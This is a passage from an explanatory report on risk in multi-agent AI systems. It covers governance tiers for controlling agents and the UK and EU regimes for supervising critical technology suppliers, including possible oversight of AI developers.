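There is little direct evidence on how well standbys work in AI teams. The *PublicAgent* results suggest that an orchestrator can be a poor substitute for a missing specialist, but they don't show how well a second copy of the specialist would do. Researchers could measure both the benefit and the delay by stopping the hub at the same point in teams that differ only in whether they have a standby.

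### Who can put these measures in place?

The shop can check its own agents' messages and limit its own buyer, but it has no such control over a supplier's agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort AI systems by who is able to control them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the report, which came out in August 2026. It has three tiers:

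- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as the shop does with its team of five.
- Under federated governance, several organisations' agents work in a shared environment with agreed rules. The shop's buyer might trade with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace, for example.
- In open environments, agents use public infrastructure, such as the open internet, and no central authority governs them.

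The shop could install a message-checking layer for its own team. In the marketplace, it could check the messages it receives, but only the marketplace's rules could require suppliers to check theirs. On the open internet, it might have no way to find out who runs the agent it is dealing with.

The report advises organisations to work out which tier a system belongs to and what controls are available there before deciding whether to use it. It also advises them to keep monitoring any system they use and to recognise which risks they can't control alone. For policymakers, the report identifies who, if anyone, can act on each risk, but it makes no policy recommendations.

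A shared model can be outside an organisation's control even in the first tier. The shop governs all five of its agents, but it can't inspect the company that develops their model or make that company recover faster from an outage.

### Supervising shared suppliers

Nagaraj and Lee argue that organisations whose agents can affect one another will spend too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others. They see this as a reason for regulation. The closest existing rules cover the technology suppliers that banks and other financial firms share.

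Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Under a 2023 law, financial regulators can then set and enforce rules for the supplier, collect information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The supplier must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

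The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports.

The European Union has similar rules in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities used these registers to help choose which suppliers to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers partly map the dependency network, but they may not make every dependency obvious, since a bank can rely on a model through another company's software.

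A lead overseer can inspect each designated supplier and recommend changes. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that 19 suppliers have been designated and that regulators can impose financial penalties in some circumstances.

By early December 2026, neither Britain nor the EU had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is on both lists for its cloud services, although it also develops foundation models. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, European officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

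In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI. According to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside AI in 53 per cent of "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to the firms.

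Supervision could make shared failures rarer or shorter without reducing the number of firms that depend on each supplier. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, cutting the chance of a shared shock from 3 to 1 per cent would lower average harm in the worst periods from 0.75 to 0.35. No evidence yet shows that supervising AI developers would have an effect this large.

The British rules also focus on keeping services running, so they are a better fit for an outage than for a faulty model update.

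British regulators have not settled how to recover the cost of the oversight and are seeking views until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Financial firms also remain responsible for managing their own suppliers and planning for failures, so supervision adds to their existing costs. Supervision could also increase shared dependence if firms treated designation as a mark of quality, although the FCA stresses that designating a supplier does not mean authorising it.
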